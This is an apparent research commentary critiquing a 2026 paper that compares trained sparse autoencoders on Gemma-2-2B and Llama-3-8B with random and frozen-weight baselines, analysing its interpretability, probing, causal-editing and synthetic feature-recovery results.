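Experiments on a randomized transformer can't answer any of these questions. The frozen baselines take their input from a trained language model, so they can't show whether that model has learned anything. If a random direction in the model's activations separates French from English, that is because the model represents the difference between the languages. The latent would be interpretable without any training of its encoder, but the model could still have learned the concept.

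Only the Frozen Encoder SAE has random activation patterns. Auto-interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A Frozen Decoder SAE learns its encoder in the usual way, so a good interpretability score for it doesn't show that random latents are interpretable.

### Design and reconstruction

Korznikov and colleagues fitted SAEs to the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text with an expansion factor of 32, which gives 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Within each comparison, the ordinary SAE and its baselines had the same initialization, data order and hyperparameters.

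Most of the results are for two kinds of SAE, BatchTopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. Korznikov and colleagues varied the average number of active latents from 80 to 320, and their detailed tables are for 160.

They also tried two ways of drawing the random directions. One spreads them evenly over all directions, and the other draws them from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so that they favour the parts of the space where activations vary most. For each baseline, the main results use the method that worked better, which was the covariance method for the Frozen Decoder and the even spread for the other two. The Frozen Decoder's random directions therefore reflect some information about the activations.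 At layer 12 of Gemma, the covariance method raised the Frozen Decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

The table gives the BatchTopK results for these choices. Top-1 and top-5 are probing accuracies.

| Model and layer | SAE | Explained variance | Top-1 | Top-5 | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
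| | Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| | Frozen Decoder | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Llama, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| | Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
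| | Frozen Decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| | Frozen Encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

None of the baselines matches the trained SAE on explained variance. The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest, scoring 0.07 to 0.11 lower, while the other two score 0.28 to 0.38 lower. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 43% for the Frozen Decoder and 53% for the Frozen Encoder. Korznikov and colleagues stress that a half-random SAE can reconstruct this much at all, which is fair, but explained variance still clearly distinguishes it from a trained one.

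### Interpretability

For the interpretability test, they drew 200 latents at random from each SAE, leaving out those that almost never fire. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, described each latent from up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. The description was then scored by detection, in which GPT-4o-mini used it to judge whether the latent fires on each of 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

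The Soft-Frozen BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. It is the only baseline whose latents respond to random directions, so it provides the most direct test of whether random latents look interpretable, and most of its latents did not.

Sparsity helps explain why 30% of them do. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about one token in 460, so a random encoder direction picks out only the tokens whose activation vectors point furthest along it. Tokens with similar vectors tend to cross the threshold together, and in a trained model similar vectors often belong to words with related meanings or uses. Some random directions will therefore pick out a group of related words. Random negatives also make these latents easy to describe, for the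 same reason as in the tests on randomized transformers.

Korznikov and colleagues' examples from the Soft-Frozen Decoder and the Frozen Encoder include latents for words expressing kindness, phrases about future deadlines and names of sports teams. These are more abstract than the typical latent of a randomized transformer, as one would expect if the abstraction comes from the trained model. But the examples were chosen from the highest-scoring latents, so they are weak evidence about the average one.

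### Sparse probing

Sparse probing tests whether a known concept corresponds to one or a few latents. To probe for the sentiment of reviews, for example, one compares each latent's average activation on positive and negative reviews and selects the k latents with the largest difference. A linear classifier then predicts the sentiment from those k latents alone. Korznikov and colleagues used five groups of tasks from SAEBench, covering professions, product reviews and their sentiment, languages, programming languages and news topics.

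At layer 12 of Gemma, a single latent from the trained BatchTopK SAE gives an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the Frozen Decoder, 0.66 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder and 0.64 for the Frozen Encoder. Guessing gives 0.5, so the baselines retain 87%, 72% and 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues think the size of the dictionary explains this. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance, and the probe uses only the best one. This explanation fits the Frozen Encoder well but the other two less well, because their encoders are trained and their best latents may have learned to respond to the concept.

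The differences grow when the probe can use five latents. The trained SAE's accuracy rises to 0.85, while the best baseline reaches 0.80 and the other two stay below 0.74. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge the larger gaps and suggest that learned latents complement one another better. But the abstract gives only the single-latent result, where the gaps are smaller.

The five-latent version of the test is also preferable because it is less noisy. When Chanin re-ran SAEBench on an SAE from layer 12 of the same Gemma model, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 with one latent, or 0.012 with five, for the difference to be reliable. The Frozen Decoder's shortfall of 0.03 in the one-latent test is therefore too small to interpret from single runs, while its shortfall of 0.05 in the five-latent test is about four times the threshold. A newer variant of the test, which uses 113 datasets instead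 of 5, has a threshold of 0.004 for one latent, so it would be good for repeating the comparison.

Good probing results may not require an SAE. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary of 16,000 concepts directly from a model's unembedding matrix and compared it with an SAE of similar size. The dictionary retained 92% to 100% of the SAE's accuracy above chance, depending on how many latents the probe could use. Training shaped the unembedding matrix, so this dictionary is not random, but the result supports the view that probing accuracy is weak evidence for the particular directions an SAE has learned.

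### Causal editing

The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity without disturbing the others. In Korznikov and colleagues' example, the SAE encodes the token "Paris" in a sentence about the city. A trained binary mask selects which latents take their values from a run on "Tokyo" instead. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation vector, and the model continues from there. If the edit targets the country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

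The final score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. An edit that changes every fact about Paris to match Tokyo scores 1 and 0, which also averages 0.5. A method that cannot edit one fact selectively can therefore still score about 0.5.

One of the Llama runs confirms this. A Frozen Decoder version of the JumpReLU SAE collapsed during training, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of exactly 0.500, but it still scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAEs score only 0.53 for Llama and 0.51 for layer 19 of Gemma. The baselines come close to the trained SAEs at these two sites mainly because the trained SAEs do poorly on editing.

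Layer 12 of Gemma is the only informative case. The trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.72 there, which is 0.22 above the floor. The Soft-Frozen Decoder does as well, at 0.73, and reaches 0.78 with 320 active latents. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.55, so its margin above the floor is about a quarter of the trained SAE's. The Frozen Encoder's margin is nearly two thirds of the trained SAE's, which is the most surprising result in the paper because training never adjusted what the Frozen Encoder's latents respond to. One possible reason is that the mask is fitted to produce the desired edit. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, the fitting process may find a useful combination even if no single latent represents a country.

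Another causal test separates the Frozen Decoder from trained dictionaries more clearly. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Makelov and colleagues tried to control which of two people a model names at the end of a sentence by editing only a few latents. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random initialization did markedly worse than SAEs with trained decoders.

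### How good is the match?

The abstract compares the baselines with trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). It appears to use whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline achieves all three scores. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 on probing but 0.55 on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing. The interpretability score is probably also the Soft-Frozen Decoder's, though the text gives its average as 0.88.

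The revised paper includes significance tests. Each measure has 30 comparisons, covering two kinds of SAE, three sites and five versions of the baselines (counting both ways of drawing random directions). The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. If there were no real differences, we would expect one or two significant results per measure at the usual 5% level.

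These counts make the baselines look somewhat worse than they are, because they include the less successful way of drawing directions for the Frozen Decoder and the Frozen Encoder. With only the better versions, Llama has six comparisons per measure, and the trained SAE was significantly better in three on probing and four on editing. Both counts include the collapsed run. The Soft-Frozen Decoder was not significantly worse on editing at any site.

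The word "match" is accurate for the Soft-Frozen Decoder on interpretability and editing, and roughly accurate for the Frozen Decoder on probing with one latent. It isn't accurate for the Frozen Encoder, or for any baseline on explained variance. How much the remaining matches show about learned directions depends on how random the Soft-Frozen Decoder is.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

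A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Let w be a latent's initial decoder direction and f the direction of a feature, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The constraint allows training to turn w towards f until it becomes

0.8w + 0.6f

This vector still has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, but its cosine with the feature is now 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so the "frozen" latent's cosine with the feature can end up about 29 times that of a typical random direction.

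If the initial cosine with the feature is c and the limit is τ, the highest cosine it can reach is

τc + √(1 − τ²) √(1 − c²)

With 73,728 latents, the latent that starts closest to a given feature has a cosine of roughly 0.10 with it, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.68.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that this baseline has almost no chance of aligning with meaningful features. They calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 initial directions. The calculation is correct, but it only concerns whether a latent can match the feature exactly. It doesn't limit how close a latent can get to a feature outside the permitted region.

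The argument holds if a feature counts as recovered only at a cosine of 0.8 or higher, the threshold in the synthetic experiments. To reach 0.8, a latent would have to start with a cosine of at least 0.28, more than 13 times the typical chance value, and practically none do. But much useful learning can happen below 0.8. A single direction with a cosine of 0.6 can account for 36% of a feature's squared length, while a typical random direction accounts for about 0.04%.

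Latents can also combine to approximate a feature f. Suppose that four latents start at right angles to f and to one another, and that each turns as far towards f as the constraint allows. If they fire together with equal strength, their shared component along f adds up faster than their unrelated starting directions do, and the sum has a cosine of 0.83 with f. This uses four active latents instead of one, but the SAE has 160 available. The encoder is unconstrained, so each latent can learn exactly when to fire.

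Korznikov and colleagues also ran the baseline with stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95. The table shows how much freedom these leave.

| Required cosine with the start | Largest turn | Highest cosine with a feature at right angles | Compared with typical chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 29 times |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 21 times |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 15 times |
| 1.00 | 0° | 0 | none beyond chance |

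Even at a limit of 0.95, good scores would not show that random directions are enough. The Frozen Decoder, which sets the limit to 1 and uses the same evenly spread starting directions, directly tests how much the freedom to move matters. At layer 12 of Gemma, raising the limit from 0.8 to 1 reduces explained variance from 0.79 to 0.43 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.56. Single-latent probing accuracy stays about the same, at 0.66 and 0.67. So the 37 degrees of movement allowed by the 0.8 limit account for most of that baseline's success at editing and much of its reconstruction quality, but apparently none of its probing accuracy.

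Korznikov and colleagues chose 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU SAE train. After 10% of the training steps, its explained variance was 0.82, against 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions still had cosines near 0.8 with their initial values. They see this as a sign of "lazy training", in which a network reduces its loss through small adjustments to nearly random parts. But a cosine of 0.8 means a direction has turned 37 degrees, which is not a small adjustment in 2,304 dimensions, and a pattern seen after a tenth of training may not hold for the finished SAE.

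Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, independently measured how far SAE decoder directions move during training on Gemma-2-2B. In an ordinary SAE, the median cosine between initial and trained directions was 0.231, so most directions had moved far. In a soft-frozen SAE, the median was 0.800, the minimum allowed. The typical direction had therefore moved as far as the constraint allowed and would presumably have moved further without it, which is hard to reconcile with lazy training.

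Noël also removed a latent's contribution and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The effect was 1.19 times as large for a trained dictionary as for a soft-frozen one, and 2.10 times as large as for an untrained one. On this measure too, the soft-frozen dictionary is closer to the trained dictionary than to the untrained one. The exact ratios deserve some caution because Noël's main finding is that such effects depend on the token at which they are measured. Researchers usually choose the token where the latent fires most strongly, but in a typical pair from six SAEs with the same initialization, that token was the same for only 13.9% of latents.

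### Features with known directions

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. Chance would not produce such a match, because the best of 3,200 random directions typically reaches only about 0.4.

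In the simpler version, every feature is equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its latents in nested groups, recovered only one. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task is solvable, and the other three fail because of how they choose their active latents or how they train. Korznikov and colleagues find TopK's success surprising and guess that its simpler activation rule is more stable.

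In the more realistic version, some features are up to 20,000 times as common as others. Three of the four architectures recovered 7% to 9% of the features with about 71% explained variance, and TopK recovered 43%. All four found almost only the most common features.

Weighting features by how often they occur makes these percentages less striking. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can thus explain most of the variance by correctly finding only the common features, while missing the rare ones that researchers may care about most. The simpler version is better evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well with the wrong directions, because its features are all equally frequent, so the SAE can't explain most of the variance by finding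 only a common few.

The artificial data may also be harder for the SAEs than real activations. It has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. If Gemma's activations really consisted of 160 active features, the number the SAEs use, there would be one for every 14 dimensions. The artificial data may be easier in another respect, because its features occur independently, while real ones are probably correlated. Korznikov and colleagues mention this limitation but doubt that adding correlations would help the SAEs.

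An appendix to the revised paper tests this on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with 16,384 known features. Many of these features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature can occur only with a more general one. The measure is the MMCS from the true features to the learned directions.

| Architecture | Explained variance, 20 active | MMCS, 20 active | Explained variance, 100 active | MMCS, 100 active |
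|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

TopK again does best. With 20 active latents it explains 90% of the variance, about the same as BatchTopK with 100, but its MMCS is much higher (0.64 against 0.49). Two SAEs can therefore explain nearly the same share of the variance but differ considerably in how well they recover the features.

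The same benchmark shows that good SAEs are hard to rank by probing because accuracy nears its maximum long before their directions match the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it and tested whether probes on their latents could detect individual features. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although their average cosine similarity with the matched true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing was still informative when the target was a combination of features, since accuracy then generally rose with feature recovery.

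TopK's success on artificial data does not seem to carry over to real models. On layer 12 of Gemma, frozen versions of the TopK SAE remained competitive with the trained one, much as with BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's good recovery is an artifact of the simplified data. Alternatively, TopK may recover more of Gemma's features in a way that the standard scores don't measure.

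### The protocol and the revised conclusion

The revised paper recommends a protocol for anyone who cites standard scores as evidence that a new kind of SAE has learned meaningful features. Researchers should train all three baselines on the same data and with the same hyperparameters as the new SAE, and draw the Frozen Decoder's directions from the covariance of the activations. They should run every test they rely on for all four SAEs, with several random seeds if possible, and report the gap for each measure separately instead of a single pass-or-fail verdict.

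The baselines would take little compute by the standards of the field. Training one SAE took about 12 hours on a single high-end GPU, so they would add about 36 hours per seed. The advice to read each gap separately is also sound, and following it would have made the paper's own abstract more informative. Given the geometry, it would also help to report how far the Soft-Frozen directions moved and to include a version with a limit close to 1. Otherwise a new SAE that ties with the Soft-Frozen Decoder might look no better than random when it has actually matched another trained SAE.

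The abstract of the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, claims at the end that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, as reproduced in a Hugging Face summary. The revised abstract, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes instead that current metrics are insufficient to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. It also specifies that three of the four architectures did badly on the artificial data, whereas the earlier abstract referred to SAEs in general. Heap and colleagues had already shifted their conclusion from the autoencoders to the metrics in the same way.

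The new conclusion is easier to defend, because a trained SAE may have better directions than a baseline with the same score. The evidence about SAEs themselves comes mainly from the artificial data, where TopK is an exception.

No rebuttal seems to have been published so far. Most later papers, including those by Chanin and Noël, repeat the headline claim that random baselines match trained SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes the more careful claim that high scores are possible even when training changes the dictionary's directions only a little. This is well supported for probing with a Frozen Decoder, but for editing, the only baseline that matches the trained SAE is the one whose directions can turn by up to 37 degrees.
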